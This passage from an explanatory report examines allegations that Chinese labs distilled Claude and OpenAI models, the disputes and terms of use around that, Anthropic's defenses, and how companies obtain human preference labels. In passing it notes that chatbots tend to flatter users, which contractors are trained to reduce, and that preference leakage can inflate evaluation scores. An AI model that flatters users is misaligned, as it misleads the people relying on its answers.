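Anthropic gives stronger evidence about who sent the requests than about what the requests achieved. It cites internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. For DeepSeek, it also describes shared payment methods and says it traced accounts to specific researchers. Outsiders cannot check the underlying records. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion, since it sells access to Claude and uses these claims to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to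 China.

If the allegation is true, it also creates a problem for evaluation. Someone who used Claude to judge a DeepSeek model might get scores inflated by preference leakage without knowing that the two models were related.

### Accusations and replies

The dispute grew in July 2026, when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, said Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model and had built an internal platform for copying from American models at scale. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. If those dates are right, Moonshot had limited time to use Fable's output in K3, but it could still have done so in a late round of training, or used other Claude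 models earlier.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers thought the accusation lacked evidence. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected it, arguing in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the American claims had no evidence or legal basis and that many American companies had themselves trained on Chinese models' output. In at least one well-documented American case, Ai2 built Olmo 3's preference pairs from the answers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Alibaba had published those models for others to use, so this case differs from obtaining output through fraudulent accounts.

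In September, three US security agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. An AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global (2026) describes their joint report, which alleges that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to improve K3 through imitation and reinforcement learning. The summary also describes opposition within the American industry, where Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorized data collection.

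Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic had meanwhile alleged that Chinese companies passed their own users' data to Claude for distillation, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). If so, the training data would combine real users' questions with Claude's output, and those users may not have known.

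These are all still allegations. Having several accusers adds less support than it seems to, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been urging the US government to act for months before the agencies' report appeared.

### What developers have written about themselves

Developers' own papers are firmer evidence, because developers had no reason to invent the practice. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review concludes that training on American models' output has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China.

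In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and built 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They warned that relying too heavily on the method could stifle original research. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating programming agents and trained a smaller model on them.

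In these two projects, the American models supplied or translated examples for other models to imitate. An April 2025 paper by Alibaba researchers comes closer to preference labelling. For languages other than Chinese, the researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o produce the training examples. They refined and scored these responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters.

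The papers show that distillation happens, but not how much it has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. Reuters also found that, in official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation but does not tell companies to use American models for it.

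### What the terms of use forbid

According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. Distillation itself is not illegal, but a company that breaks the terms can lose its account or face a claim for breach of contract, which is different from the theft that some US officials allege. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers it accuses would have broken its access rules however they used the answers.

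The terms apply less clearly to a reward model than to a chatbot, since a reward model produces only scores. OpenAI's business terms from late 2023 allowed customers to train models that classify or organise data, provided they did not distribute or sell those models to others. This exception might cover a private reward model, but it would not cover a published one like UltraRM or a rival chatbot trained with its scores.

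Enforcement has so far been selective. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that academics and American developers of open models worried about these clauses in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry faded during 2024 and no company took action against the smaller developers. He argues that a complete ban would be almost impossible to enforce while companies sell access to their best models.

Anthropic is instead trying technical defences, and early evidence suggests that they have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%, according to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic measured this itself, and distillers try to stay hidden, so the true reduction could be smaller if some of their traffic went unrecognised. Such defences affect only new labels, not the synthetic preference data that other developers have already published.

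### What laboratories disclose and what they still pay for

Developers disclose the most when they publish the data itself, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3's preference pairs. NVIDIA has stated how many human-annotated examples went into its Nemotron-4 chatbot, and Meta reported in 2023 that it had collected about 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2's reward models. At Lambert's price of $1 to $10 per human label, that many would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million today.

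It is unclear how much Meta gained from that expense. Cui and colleagues compared their 13-billion-parameter UltraRM, trained partly on GPT-4's labels, with published results for Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter helpfulness model. Meta's model was ahead by 1.0 point on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, 1.5 on OpenAI's summaries and 6.3 on Stanford's preference data. It was also more than five times as large, so the difference in labels may not explain its lead.

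The companies with the most widely used chatbots publish much less about where their labels come from, and the best information on OpenAI's human rating comes from leaked documents. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. For each conversation, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible replies. OpenAI says it first filters out personal details, but acknowledges that some get through. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

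The contractors follow written guides, so their ratings reflect OpenAI's policy as well as their own taste. The documents show them training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that chatbot judges differed most from people on flattery, so a company trying to reduce it would have good reason not to rely on a chatbot's labels alone. The contractors still have to guess what a user wanted, although they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier requests.

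Ratings like these could train a reward model, test a new version of ChatGPT or check a chatbot labeller's work, and outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI divides them among these uses. Nor can they tell how much AI companies spend on ratings. Reuters reported in 2025 that the labelling firm Surge AI had earned more than $1 billion in the previous year, ahead of Scale AI's $870 million, but such firms also sell written answers, test questions and expert problem-solving. Lambert thinks people are still essential for establishing correct answers and for tasks at the edge of what models can do, and much of the money may go to that work.

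The rules against AI use are more direct evidence that customers want human judgement specifically. OpenAI could generate the verdicts that contractors copy from a chatbot for a fraction of a cent each. Mercor says it invests heavily in detecting such copying.
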